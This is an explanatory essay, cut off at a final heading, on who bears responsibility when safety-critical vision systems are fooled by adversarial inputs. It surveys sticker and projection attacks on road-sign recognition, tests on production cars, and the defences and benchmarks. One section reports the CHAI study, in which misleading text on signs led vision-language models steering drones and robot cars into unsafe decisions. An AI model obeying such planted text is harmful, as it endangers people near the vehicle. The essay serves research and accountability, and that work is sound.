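# Engineer responsibility for robustness to adversarial inputs in safety-critical machine-learning products

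## How a safety-critical classifier can be fooled, and what responsibility means

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. In a driverless car, it may take a camera image of a road sign and return "stop" or "speed limit 45". In a hospital, it may take a scan and return "malignant" or "benign", and at a security gate it may match a face to a name. Engineers now build most classifiers by machine learning. They give the program many labelled pictures, and an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the labels, so nobody has to write rules for what a stop sign looks like. A product is safety-critical if its failure can injure or kill, and many such products now contain a classifier.

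Someone who studies a classifier can often find a change to its input that produces a wrong answer, even when a person would notice nothing wrong. An adversarial input (most researchers write "adversarial example") is one that someone has altered or made on purpose to get a wrong output from a machine-learning model. If an injury follows, the person who altered the input is an obvious suspect, and perhaps so are the company that sold the product, the supplier of the model, the operator and any engineer who knew that this could happen.

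### How a small change flips the answer

To a classifier a picture is a list of numbers, which record the brightness of each colour at each point. Write x for that list and f(x) for the label that the classifier gives it. The attacker looks for a second list of numbers, r, to add to the first, such that

f(x + r) ≠ f(x), with ‖r‖ ≤ ε.

In words, the altered picture gets a different label from the original, and the change is no larger than a bound, ε, fixed in advance. Some researchers limit the largest change to any single number in the picture, while others limit the overall distance between the two pictures. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They looked for the smallest change that would produce a label they had chosen, and found one, very hard to see, for every sample they tried on every network they studied. In one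 set of photographs, the network labelled every altered version "ostrich".

Random noise reduces accuracy far less than deliberate changes do. When the same researchers added noise to images of handwritten digits until a person could hardly read them, the classifier still got 51 percent right. Deliberate changes about one-sixteenth as strong reduced its accuracy to zero. A manufacturer could therefore test a product on thousands of grainy pictures and never find the problem.

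*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation of why this happens. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each number in a picture by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. The attacker changes every number by a tiny amount ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, so that every change pushes the score the same way. With n numbers and weights of average size m, the score moves by ε × m × n. For a colour picture of 150,000 numbers, with weights of 0.01 and a change of 0.007, which in one of the paper's tests matched the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, the score moves by 10.5. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically move it by about 0.03. In one of the paper's experiments, a simple classifier that confused handwritten 3s and 7s 1.6 percent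 of the time was wrong 99 percent of the time after a much larger change of this kind (0.25 instead of 0.007), though people could still read the digits.

It is less clear whether the same arithmetic explains the failures of large networks. That explanation assumes that a network behaves like the weighted sum near a given picture. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found that networks are less linear in the attacker's direction than in a random one, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts, even though the attack still works.

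Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a model or product keeps working correctly under adversarial inputs of a stated kind. *DeepFool* (2015) defines it most narrowly, as the size of the smallest change to a particular picture that alters the classifier's label. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), which concerns a type of network common in image recognition, still describes the problem in terms of a very small distance between two inputs. The kind of input has to be stated because a model that withstands invisible changes to every pixel may still fail when someone covers a fifth of a sign with stickers. A manufacturer's claim that its product is "robust" therefore means little unless the manufacturer specifies which kinds of input the product withstands.

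### From data files to road signs

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy and glossary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, trace the history back past the current networks to a theoretical work of 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups independently used the arithmetic of training to adjust the picture so that it misled the model, rather than adjusting the model to fit the picture. One was Szegedy's group, and the other was Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), whose *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* was first presented at a conference in 2013. In 2014 Goodfellow's group reduced the search to a single quick calculation. These attacks all altered data files, but in 2016 Kurakin and colleagues printed altered pictures and found that many still fooled a classifier through a phone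 camera. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) then attacked road sign classifiers in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, and in 2018 much the same team extended the method to the more complex programs that find signs in a whole street scene.

A physical attack is an adversarial input placed in the world, such as a pattern on a road sign. It is harder to carry out than an attack on a file because the attacker controls only the sign's surface, the camera sees it from changing distances and angles, and printers do not reproduce every colour faithfully. Eykholt and colleagues therefore searched for one pattern that worked on average across many photographs of a stop sign taken under different conditions. They confined the pattern to patches shaped like graffiti and penalised colours that a printer would get wrong. The resulting stickers were plainly visible,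 so the "small change" of the formula no longer describes them well, but they looked like vandalism, which drivers ignore.

For the road test, the team fixed a phone to a car, drove towards the sign from about 250 feet away at up to 20 miles an hour, and checked every tenth frame of the video. Their classifier labeled the stickered stop sign "speed limit 45" in 84.8 percent of those frames, and in 100 percent when a poster covered the whole sign.

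These numbers come from a classifier the researchers had built themselves, and they cut the sign out of each frame by hand before the classifier saw it. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) objected in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* that no car works like that. A car needs a detector, a program that searches the whole scene, draws a box around each object and then labels it. The boxes are never quite accurate, so the pattern keeps shifting within them. Lu and colleagues ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the original team's videos, and both found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones.

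The word "currently" in that title was justified. Two months later, *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017) reported a pattern designed to fool YOLO, and *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) gave the full results. Outdoors, YOLO missed the stop sign in 72.5 percent of video frames when the attack used a poster and 63.5 percent when it used stickers. Lu's group had been right about the signs they tested, and they had said explicitly that detectors might not be immune.

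Both sides were still arguing at the model level, about what a classifier or detector does by itself. A result at the system level concerns the whole product, including its other sensors, memory and fallbacks. A vehicle may compare several frames before it acts, or use a stored map that shows a stop sign at a junction. Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, point out that a car whose camera misreads a sign might still recognise it with lidar, which measures shape and distance with laser light. No vehicle in the stop sign experiments had to decide whether to brake, and the 2018 team left real autonomous vehicles to future work. Tests on products in use provide separate evidence. Most of the published warnings an engineer could have read are about the model level, although an injured person cares about the system level.

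The attackers in these experiments also knew the inner workings of the model, which a stranger on the street probably wouldn't. A transfer attack doesn't require that knowledge, because the attacker prepares the input on one model and uses it against another whose internals are unknown. Success rates vary widely. Szegedy and colleagues fed the adversarial inputs made for each of six small models to the other five, and the share that fooled the second model ranged from 2 percent to 87 percent depending on the pair. In the 2018 road sign work, Eykholt and colleagues took the poster they had designed for YOLO and showed it to Faster R-CNN, which failed in 85.9 percent of frames in the laboratory and 40.2 percent outdoors. Keeping a model secret makes an attack harder, but a manufacturer can't assume that secrecy will be enough.

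### What is not an adversarial input

Classifiers make many mistakes even when no one is attacking them. The road sign classifier in the 2017 experiment was right on 91 percent of its ordinary test pictures, so it got about one in eleven wrong. A buyer can learn the rate of these ordinary errors from a fair test.

Classifiers can also fail in unusual conditions that no attacker caused. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) separates intentional failures from unintentional ones, which include failures caused by fog, changes in brightness, and surroundings unlike those in which the developers tested. It also reports a criticism of the whole field, that the wind knocking down a stop sign is a more realistic danger than an attacker altering one. That criticism is relevant to how a developer should spend a limited safety budget, but it doesn't make attacks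 any less possible.

Poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker slips false examples into the training data, and the model gives wrong answers even to unaltered inputs. In one experiment that Siva Kumar and colleagues describe, researchers corrupted 8 percent of the training data for a model that sets doses of the blood thinner warfarin, and the dose changed by about 75 percent for half the patients. A related attack, the backdoor, leaves the model accurate unless the input contains a secret signal. Researchers have built a sign classifier that reads stop signs as speed limits only when a particular sticker is present.

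That sticker and an adversarial one could look identical to a passer-by. The adversarial sticker exploits a weakness that the developers never intended, while the other triggers a fault that somebody planted in the model. An investigator would have to examine the model, and perhaps its training data, to tell which had happened, and the answer could shift much of the blame from whoever placed the sticker to someone in the model's supply chain.

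Breaking into a computer differs from all of these because the intruder gets past a password or exploits a bug, and can then change the software or the data directly. Someone who puts a sticker on a sign never touches the vehicle's computer, which runs as its makers left it. People disagree about whether the law should still treat such a trick as hacking.

### Responsibility, accountability and liability

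People often use "responsibility", "accountability" and "liability" interchangeably. Responsibility here means having a duty or deserving blame. Accountability means having to explain what happened and answer for it. Liability means having to pay or be punished under the law.

A mechanic skips the brake check on an office lift and signs the form as though he had done it. A week later the lift drops half a floor and a passenger breaks an ankle. The mechanic is responsible, because the check was his job and he lied about it. The building's safety manager had no reason to doubt the form, but she is accountable because she must explain to the inspector why the lift was running. The mechanic's employer is liable for the passenger's compensation, even if its directors did nothing wrong, because many legal systems make a firm pay for its employees' careless work.

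One person can also bear all three, and the mechanic might well face a claim or a prosecution of his own. Responsibility includes both duty and blame, but a person can have a duty, carry it out properly, and deserve no blame when the harm comes anyway.

### The stop sign case

The following accident is invented. A company makes driverless delivery vehicles and uses a supplier's vision model, the part that finds and reads road signs. An engineer at the company discovers that a printed pattern can make the model miss a stop sign, and reports it. Managers postpone the fix because it would delay the launch, and the vehicles go into service on schedule.

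Eight months after the engineer's report, a stranger attaches a printed pattern to a stop sign. One of the vehicles fails to recognize the sign, drives into the junction and injures a cyclist. A remote operator is on duty at the time.

The stranger has carried out a physical attack, which may also be a transfer attack if he prepared the pattern on a freely available model. The product had a known weakness, meaning any susceptibility to adversarial inputs that someone had published for that type of model, or found in the particular product, before the injury. Both are true here. The error began at the model level and became a system failure when neither the rest of the vehicle nor anyone watching it compensated for the missed sign.

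In 2018, Calo and colleagues imagined a similar accident to test the reach of US anti-hacking law. In their scenario, the founder of a driverless car company learns of the trick from his engineer and defaces signs near a competitor's plant. One of the competitor's cars then misses a sign and hits another vehicle, injuring a person. Unlike the founder, who has inside knowledge and an obvious motive, the stranger in the stop sign case has no known connection to anyone, so attention turns sooner to the people who built, sold and supervised the vehicle.

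The facts above do not settle who should be held responsible for the cyclist's injuries. It is unclear whether the stranger wanted to hurt someone or was playing a prank, what the supplier had told the company about its model, how many seconds the operator had to act, and whether the postponed fix would have worked against this pattern.

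## What attacks have been shown to do to products in use

In the stop sign case, the managers knew of the weakness because an engineer had told them. With real products, it is usually harder to say who knew what. A company can truthfully say it did not know its own vehicle was vulnerable, even when the weakness has been in the research literature for years. A weakness can be "known" in at least four senses.

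### Four levels of knowledge

- Known to science: researchers have published the weakness for that type of model.
- Known in the industry: the companies that make and supply such products are generally aware of it, whether or not any of them has tested its own.
- Known for this product: someone has demonstrated it on the particular product, in a version that people use.
- Known to these managers: the people who could have delayed the launch, paid for a fix or withdrawn the product had heard of it.

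Knowledge of a weakness can reach these levels in any order. An engineer may find a fault that nobody has published, and a product's managers may not hear that an outside researcher has shown it fails. Published papers are enough to prove what scientists knew, but proving what managers knew usually takes a company's emails and minutes, or a careless public statement.

By 2026, researchers had clearly established that vehicle cameras were vulnerable to attack. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, survey attacks on cameras and lidar, including attacks on the detection of pedestrians, other vehicles, lane markings and signs. In one experiment they describe, reflected sunlight on a 30 km/h sign led a classifier to read it as 80 km/h. They also cite two fatal crashes, one in Florida with a Tesla on Autopilot and one in Arizona with a self-driving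 Uber, as reasons to want more reliable vision, but they attribute neither to an attacker.

The industry has known for years too. In *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1*, Beene (2020) quotes Steve Povolny, then head of advanced threat research at the security company McAfee. Povolny said that manufacturers and vendors were "aware of the problem" but that the industry still had many blind spots. He was an outsider, but public statements by two of the makers support his account.

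### Tests on vehicles that people can buy

Most of the attacks in the survey worked on models that researchers had downloaded or trained themselves, so a car maker could fairly object that its product is different. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested this objection on four vehicles from the 2023 and 2024 model years, each from one of the fifteen best-selling brands in the United States. They listed five car models, including the four they tested, but did not say which result came from which car.

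The team reproduced three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector, including the one by Eykholt's group. They prepared each on two freely available detectors rather than on the vehicles' own systems, so these were transfer attacks. The targets were a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign. Two of the vehicles could read stop signs and three could read speed limits (one could read both), which gave five pairings of vehicle and sign. Testing the six versions of the attack on each pairing gave 30 combinations. The researchers drove past each altered sign three times at 5 mph, on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. They counted an attack as successful if the vehicle failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

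The attack had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked every time in the other two, an overall success rate of 6.67 percent. The average in the original papers was 51.6 percent, also for attacks built on one model and used against another.

The 6.67 percent figure is an average that matches no single vehicle's risk. Both successes were against one vehicle's stop sign function, and that vehicle read every altered speed limit sign correctly. The attack by Eykholt's group succeeded against the stop sign function in all three runs, although the original paper had reported only 18.9 percent success against an unfamiliar model. Most of these products were therefore much more resistant than the laboratory models, but one function of one product was less resistant, and a manager who relied on the average would have badly underestimated that car's risk.

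Part of the explanation is that most of the vehicles remembered signs. The team showed each vehicle a sign for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the empty spot. Three of the four still treated the sign as present until they had passed it. An attacker trying to hide a sign from such a vehicle has to succeed throughout the approach, because one correct reading is enough for the vehicle to remember the sign.

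Suppose a vehicle remembers any sign it reads and has n chances to read one, and an attack defeats each chance independently with probability p. Hiding a sign requires the attack to succeed every time, which has probability pⁿ. Making the vehicle register a sign that isn't there requires only one success, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.5 and n = 5, hiding the sign works about 3 percent of the time and the false sign about 97 percent. Most earlier researchers averaged over video frames and would have scored both attacks at 50 percent. When Wang and colleagues rescored the three hiding attacks on six standard detectors as though each had this memory, the average success rate fell from 39.1 percent to 12.6 percent.

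Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the vehicle that failed had it and the only vehicle without it resisted all six versions of the attack. The researchers call memory a potential major factor and do not explain why one stop sign function was so weak.

Their test may also understate the danger in some ways and overstate it in others. At 5 mph a vehicle has more time to detect a sign than it would on the road, so the attacks might work better at normal speeds. But an attack counted as a success if the display was wrong, and no vehicle had to brake. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) describes earlier work in which attacks that defeated a detector more than 70 percent of the time could still fail to affect a complete driving system with tracking, planning and control. The team estimates that its findings apply to at least a third of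 the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is generous, because it counts every car that five brands sold, and the team tested only one model from each of four brands.

Wang and colleagues told all the manufacturers what they had found. The maker of the product with the stop sign weakness has therefore known about it at least since then, although the paper does not establish whether the news reached anyone who could order a fix. The owners are worse off because they know that one of five models has the weakness but cannot tell which.

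False signs have turned out to be the more serious threat to products. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, tested patterns that a car registers as a sign but most people do not. In 97 percent of runs, vehicles from two leading brands displayed a 5 km/h limit or a warning of children crossing where no such sign stood. Of 121 people shown images of the patterns, only 21 percent took them for the real sign. The vehicles only displayed the result, but in a simulator a false stop sign made a car stop for no reason in all ten trials.

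The stranger in the stop sign case tried to hide a sign, which is the harder attack. If the delivery vehicle had a memory like that of the three cars, one correct reading from farther away would have saved the cyclist. The engineer's report was about the supplier's model, so the managers may not have learned from it whether the vehicle had any such protection.

### What Tesla and Mobileye said

Two companies have answered findings of this kind in public, and their answers show what they knew.

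Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) reports that stickers on a road surface led Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, to steer a car into the oncoming lane. In a reply printed with the finding, Tesla did not dispute what the car had done, but said it was "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override Autopilot at any time with the steering wheel or the brakes and should always be ready to do so. The South China Morning Post reported that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote on Twitter, "Solid work by Keen, as usual." These responses are strong evidence that Tesla's managers knew of the weakness.

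Tesla's argument depends on a driver who reacts in time. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* cites a later demonstration in which patches on the road made a car leave its lane within a driver's reaction time, so even an attentive driver might be too late. The argument also doesn't apply to a driverless vehicle. The company in the stop sign case could at most point to its remote operator, who may have had less time and a worse view than someone behind the wheel.

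The lab had also taken control of a car's steering by breaking into its computer. Tesla replied in the same 2019 document that it had fixed the main flaw with updates in 2017 and 2018, and made the broader claim that it had never seen a customer affected by any of the research in the report. Tesla was describing its own product, and a maker would learn of a sticker attack only if somebody connected a crash with stickers on the road, which the attacker might have removed by then.

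The second exchange concerned a camera from Mobileye, a supplier then owned by Intel. In February 2020 McAfee reported that a small piece of tape on a 35 mph sign had made the camera in a 2016 Tesla read the sign as 85 mph. The cruise control started to speed the car up, but the researcher at the wheel braked well before it reached 85 mph, and nobody was hurt. The attack seemed to work only with an early version of the cruise control, and only if the driver had switched it on in a particular way.

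McAfee had told Tesla about the weakness on 27 September 2019 and Mobileye on 3 October, more than four months before it published. McAfee reported that both companies were grateful but that neither had expressed any plan to fix the cameras already on the road. Mobileye said that newer versions dealt with the problem, and McAfee's very limited test of a 2020 vehicle supported this. Claims about a product therefore have to specify the version, because Mobileye could truthfully say that its current camera had no such weakness while the owner of a 2016 car was still driving with it.

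Beene reports that Mobileye publicly responded that the altered sign could also fool human drivers, that it had designed the camera to assist drivers, not replace them, and that autonomous vehicles would also rely on maps and other sources. According to Digital Trends, Intel disputed that this was an adversarial attack at all, because the tape might have fooled people too.

The altered sign was an adversarial input as defined here, however a person would have read it. But Intel's point is serious if the question is whether the camera did worse than a person. McAfee says that many people who saw the sign did not realise anyone had altered it, but that doesn't show whether they read it as 35 or 85. A driver who read 85 would probably notice that the limit made no sense on that road.

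Mobileye made a similar argument about a different experiment. *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera* (2021) found that a Mobileye 630 PRO, a driver assistance product, issued a false notification about a traffic sign projected by a drone. Ars Technica's *Signs from above* covered a similar test by researchers at Ben-Gurion University. Senior Mobileye executives who discussed the test with Ars Technica did not accept that it counted as "spoofing", which they defined by how a human would interpret the input. That definition fits the tape better than the projection, because the fake sign needed to appear for only a tenth of a second and many people would not have noticed it.

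### Written instructions and false distances

Researchers have recently found weaknesses in newer kinds of systems, which are further from products on the road. Some engineers now want to use large vision-language models, which take pictures and text together and answer in words, to plan what a drone or car does next. Because these models can read words in a picture, *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a sign with misleading words could change a model's decision. It tested two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the openly available InternVL, in the following settings.

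| Decision | Source of the images | Attack success, GPT-4o | Attack success, InternVL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone chooses a safe roof to land on | Simulator | 72.8% | 66.4% |
| Drone identifies a police car | Simulator | 92.0% | 92.5% |
| Car chooses its next manoeuvre | Recorded street photographs | 81.8% | 54.7% |
| Small robot car stops or proceeds, sign on the obstacle | The robot's own camera | 87.8% | 54.3% |
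| Small robot car stops or proceeds, sign beside the obstacle | The robot's own camera | 92.5% | 42.1% |

Only the robot car test was physical, and the researchers scored the commands that the models produced for photographs from the car's camera. With no sign present, GPT-4o wrongly output a command to proceed 4.3 percent of the time, and InternVL did so 17.4 percent of the time. In one case, GPT-4o's written explanation mentioned a possible collision but then concluded from the sign that it was safe to move forward. The researchers also ran complete simulated drone flights. The drone always chose the clear roof when there was no sign, but went to the dangerous one in 92 percent of runs when there was a sign.

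Burbano and colleagues tested two models, both now old and neither specially trained for driving, and did not test a production vehicle. Researchers know that this type of model has the weakness, but this work does not show that any particular product has it. A company that builds a vehicle around such a model today would still find it hard to claim that nobody could have warned it.

The newest finding is that a projected pattern can make a vehicle misjudge distance. A vehicle with two cameras side by side can calculate an object's distance from how much its position shifts between the two pictures, since near objects shift more than distant ones. If a pattern repeats, the software may match a stripe in one picture with the neighbouring stripe in the other and get the distance wrong. University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*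 (2026) describes a test in which researchers projected a pattern onto the back of a vehicle. A system positioned behind the vehicle calculated that part of it was closer than it really was, by enough to trigger automatic braking. The team found the same fault in several sensors, in traditional software and in AI models, and tested defences in simulation and on a real vehicle at a closed site.

The university slightly overstates the case when it calls this a previously overlooked vulnerability. *DepthVanish*, a 2025 conference paper, had already reported an attack on stereo depth that worked in real-world conditions on the Intel RealSense, a commercially available depth camera. The Florida team adds the common cause and the link to braking. Its leader, Sara Rampazzi, also points out that an ordinary striped fence can produce the same error without an attacker. Makers would therefore have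 to address the error even if they considered attacks far-fetched.

### Why not just knock the sign over?

Many engineers doubt that these attacks matter much on the road. The best-known case for doubt is *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), co-written by Ian Goodfellow, whose 2014 paper helped start the field. Its example is an attacker who wants to make driverless cars crash at a junction. Putting a subtle pattern on a sign takes skill and effort, and it may not work because the attacker doesn't know the car's model. Knocking the sign over or covering it with a bag takes no skill or knowledge of machine learning, works in any light and from any angle, and already happens without attackers.

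They add that a driverless car has to cope with missing signs anyway, because wind blows signs down and some junctions lack a sign they ought to have. People also wear T-shirts with speed limits printed on them, and no detector finds every ordinary stop sign. They mainly criticise a group of more than fifty papers on defences against tiny changes to a picture. They could find no real product for which an attacker would need a change that nobody could see, and they doubt the value of a classifier that resists such changes if it reads ordinary signs less well.

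There are several replies to this argument, but none fully answers it. People notice a fallen sign, and the road authority puts it back, whereas a pattern that looks like graffiti can stay up for weeks. Gilmer and colleagues accept part of this. They say that a less visible attack may last longer and be easier to deny, but they treat this as an advantage for the attacker rather than something he needs.

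A missing sign also cannot make a car speed up or brake for no reason. The patterns that Ma and colleagues tested can go on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of another vehicle, so the attacker never has to touch a road sign. An ordinary fake speed limit sign would often have the same effect with less effort, but a readable sign will also attract the attention of drivers and the police, while most people did not recognise these patterns as signs.

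The tests on production vehicles give the sceptics some support they lacked in 2018. Of 30 attempts to hide a sign, 28 failed, so putting a bag over the sign is clearly more dependable. The other two worked every time, though, and a prankster who copies a pattern from the internet does not need to choose the most efficient method.

The sceptical argument is a weaker defence for a manufacturer than it may seem. Gilmer and colleagues were advising researchers on which problems to study, and they based their advice on the premise that a driverless car must be safe at a junction where the sign is missing. In the stop sign case, the delivery vehicle drove into the junction because it did not detect a sign, and it would presumably have done the same if a storm had blown the sign down.

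## How much robustness engineers can build in

A company can't fairly be blamed for leaving out a defence that nobody knew how to build. The managers in the stop sign case deserve criticism for postponing the fix only if a fix was available and would have made the accident less likely. Engineers can make the model harder to fool, or they can design the rest of the vehicle so that a fooled model does less damage. Models have become much harder to fool since 2018, but the best ones still fail on a large share of pictures altered to fool them, and hardening a model usually makes it somewhat less accurate on ordinary pictures.

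### Training the model on attacks

The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, in which engineers attack the model while it is still learning. Goodfellow's group introduced the idea in 2014, and *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) put it in the form that most later work uses:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖r‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + r), y) ]

As before, x is a picture, r is the attacker's change and ε is the largest change allowed. The correct label is y, and θ is the set of internal numbers that training adjusts. The loss, L, measures how wrong the model's answer is. The inner max searches for the allowed change that maximizes L. E averages the result over all the training pictures, and the outer min adjusts θ to minimize that average. Ordinary training is the same without the inner search.

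Nobody can find the worst change for every picture, so engineers approximate it. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used a common method in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. The program starts from a small random change and calculates whether to raise or lower each number in the picture to increase the loss. It moves each number 2 units in that direction, on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, and cuts any total change larger than 8 units back to 8. After ten rounds, it adjusts the model to give the right answer for the altered picture. The ten rounds make each training step take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

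The model learns to resist only the kind of change that the engineers searched for, and a sticker changes some numbers by far more than 8 steps. Engineers can search for sticker-like patterns instead, but they have to limit the stickers' size and position in advance, and an attacker can ignore those limits.

### What the benchmarks show

RobustBench is a public ranking of hardened models by robust accuracy, which is the share of test pictures that a model still labels correctly after an attack. Its organisers run the same set of four attacks, called AutoAttack, on every entry, and they record a lower score if someone finds a stronger attack. The best-known version of the ranking uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories such as cats, ships and trucks. Other versions use CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, and ImageNet, which has a thousand categories and larger pictures.

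| Pictures and largest change | Model | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | Best entry | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, 8 steps | Best entry | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, 4 steps | Best entry | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The ImageNet figures come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which also reports that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024. The figures may be slightly too high because the top-ranked ImageNet model uses a technique called MeanSparse. Stronger attacks have lowered the scores of models that use MeanSparse by two to just over three points on the two CIFAR rankings.

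On CIFAR-10, the best hardened model is much larger than the ordinary model in the table and was trained on hundreds of millions of extra computer-generated pictures, so the gap of about one point in ordinary accuracy probably understates the accuracy lost to hardening. The best ordinary model that Bunzel lists for CIFAR-10 scores 99.5 percent and makes less than a tenth as many mistakes as the hardened one. For a fairer comparison, Bunzel matched nearly all of 186 hardened models with ordinary models of the same or a closely related design. The hardened models were on average 3.5 to 17.5 points less accurate, depending on the test. At most a handful beat their match, and by less than half a point.

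One possible explanation for this loss of accuracy is that ordinary models rely partly on faint patterns that help to tell a cat from a dog, but that an attacker can reverse with a tiny change to the picture. Adversarial training discourages the model from using those patterns, so it also loses their help with ordinary pictures.

Bartoldson and colleagues, whose model holds first place on CIFAR-10, estimated how far the method could go. They trained models of many sizes on different amounts of data, fitted a curve to the results and extended it. The curve levels off at about 90 percent robust accuracy. They estimated that matching human performance would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. Their best model had needed a little over 10²¹ operations.

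They then asked why the curve stops short of 100 percent. Three members of the team and GPT-4 reviewed the 2,629 attacked pictures, out of 10,000, that had fooled the best model. They concluded that 727 no longer fitted their original label, because the attack had made one animal look like another or blurred it beyond recognition. Assuming people would label all the other pictures correctly, their average score would be about 90 percent. When the researchers removed the 727 pictures, the model's score rose from 73.71 to 79.49 percent. Three team members are a very small sample, but the result suggests that some of the failures come from flaws in the benchmark, and that a model could match a person and still score well below 100 percent.

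Later work doesn't offer an easy way around this limit. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that a model that gets better at ordinary inputs does not necessarily get better at adversarial ones. Letting a model do more computation before it answers can help a great deal, but only if its training has prepared it to use that computation. A vehicle approaching a junction also has little time for extra computation.

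Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, suggest a deeper reason for the slow progress. They studied the set of all images, including meaningless ones, that a network classifies as a cat with high confidence. Each CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and in an ordinary network this set extends in about 3,060 independent directions, while real pictures of cats vary in only about 20. Because the set extends in nearly every direction, almost any picture of something else lies close to it, and a small change is enough to make the network classify that picture as a cat. Across 18 networks, those with more directions had lower robust accuracy, and even the most robust had far more directions than real pictures do. This is a correlation, supported by a simplified mathematical model, and it doesn't provide a method for training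 a more robust network.

### Why published defences failed

Anyone who picked a defence from the research literature would have had a good chance of picking one that didn't work. RobustBench began because there were more than 2,000 papers on the subject and nobody could tell which methods worked and which only seemed to because of weak tests. Four of the defences on its CIFAR-10 ranking score below 1.5 percent, hardly better than no defence, and two of those appeared at leading conferences.

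The usual mistake was to test a defence only against existing attacks. Most attacks calculate how small changes to each pixel value would affect the model's answer, then follow that slope towards a wrong answer. Some defences added a step that made the slope flat or random. These attacks then failed, so the defence appeared to work, although equally small changes to the picture could still produce a wrong answer. An attacker who knows about the step can replace it with a smooth approximation when calculating the slope, or use a transfer attack.

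Robustness tests can overstate a model's accuracy under attack by more than 7 percentage points. A defence published in 2021 seemed to raise an existing hardened model's robust accuracy from 66.56 to 71.28 percent under AutoAttack. When researchers also tried attacks prepared on the original model, the score fell to 64.20 percent, lower than without the defence. Another model's score fell from 18.50 to 7.40 percent when researchers ran attacks with more attempts.

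The US standards institute's taxonomy (NIST, 2025) describes a study in which researchers defeated 13 published defences by designing a new attack for each, and it recommends this kind of test. But even a well-designed test can only show that certain attacks failed. Salvatore and colleagues point out that measured robust accuracy is always an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because somebody may later find a better attack.

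### Certificates

A certified defence replaces the failed search for an attack with a proof that no attack of a certain size exists. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the best-known method. The program makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. Suppose the classifier gives the top answer with probability p₁ and the runner-up with probability p₂, and σ is the strength of the noise. Then no change smaller than

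R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, R is about 0.64. A stronger majority gives a larger R. So does stronger noise, as long as the classifier can still recognise the picture through it.

R measures the overall size of a change to a picture. An R of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel from black to white, or 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness steps each. On ImageNet, the method classified 49 percent of pictures correctly with a guarantee against any change smaller than 0.5, and its ordinary accuracy was 67 percent. For changes up to 3.0, the guaranteed share fell to 12 percent and ordinary accuracy fell to 44 percent.

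Such a certificate guarantees that the classifier's answer will not change, but not that the answer is right. The program estimates the probabilities from a sample, so there is also a small chance that the certificate is wrong. Its most important limit is that it covers no change larger than R. A sticker that turns a patch of ten pixels by ten from black to white makes a total change of 10, more than three times the largest size that Cohen and colleagues reported for ImageNet. The certificate is therefore of little use against the stickers that researchers have put on stop signs. Cohen and colleagues also proved that R can't be any larger if the two probabilities are all that is known about the classifier, so better mathematics alone would not extend the certificate to stickers.

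Other researchers use formal verification, which checks a network's calculations directly and needs no random noise. It is slow and works best on small networks. One verified model on RobustBench has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24 percent on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 32.64 percent, so the proven bound was almost exact. But the model classified only 44.73 percent of unaltered images correctly.

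### Checking the input

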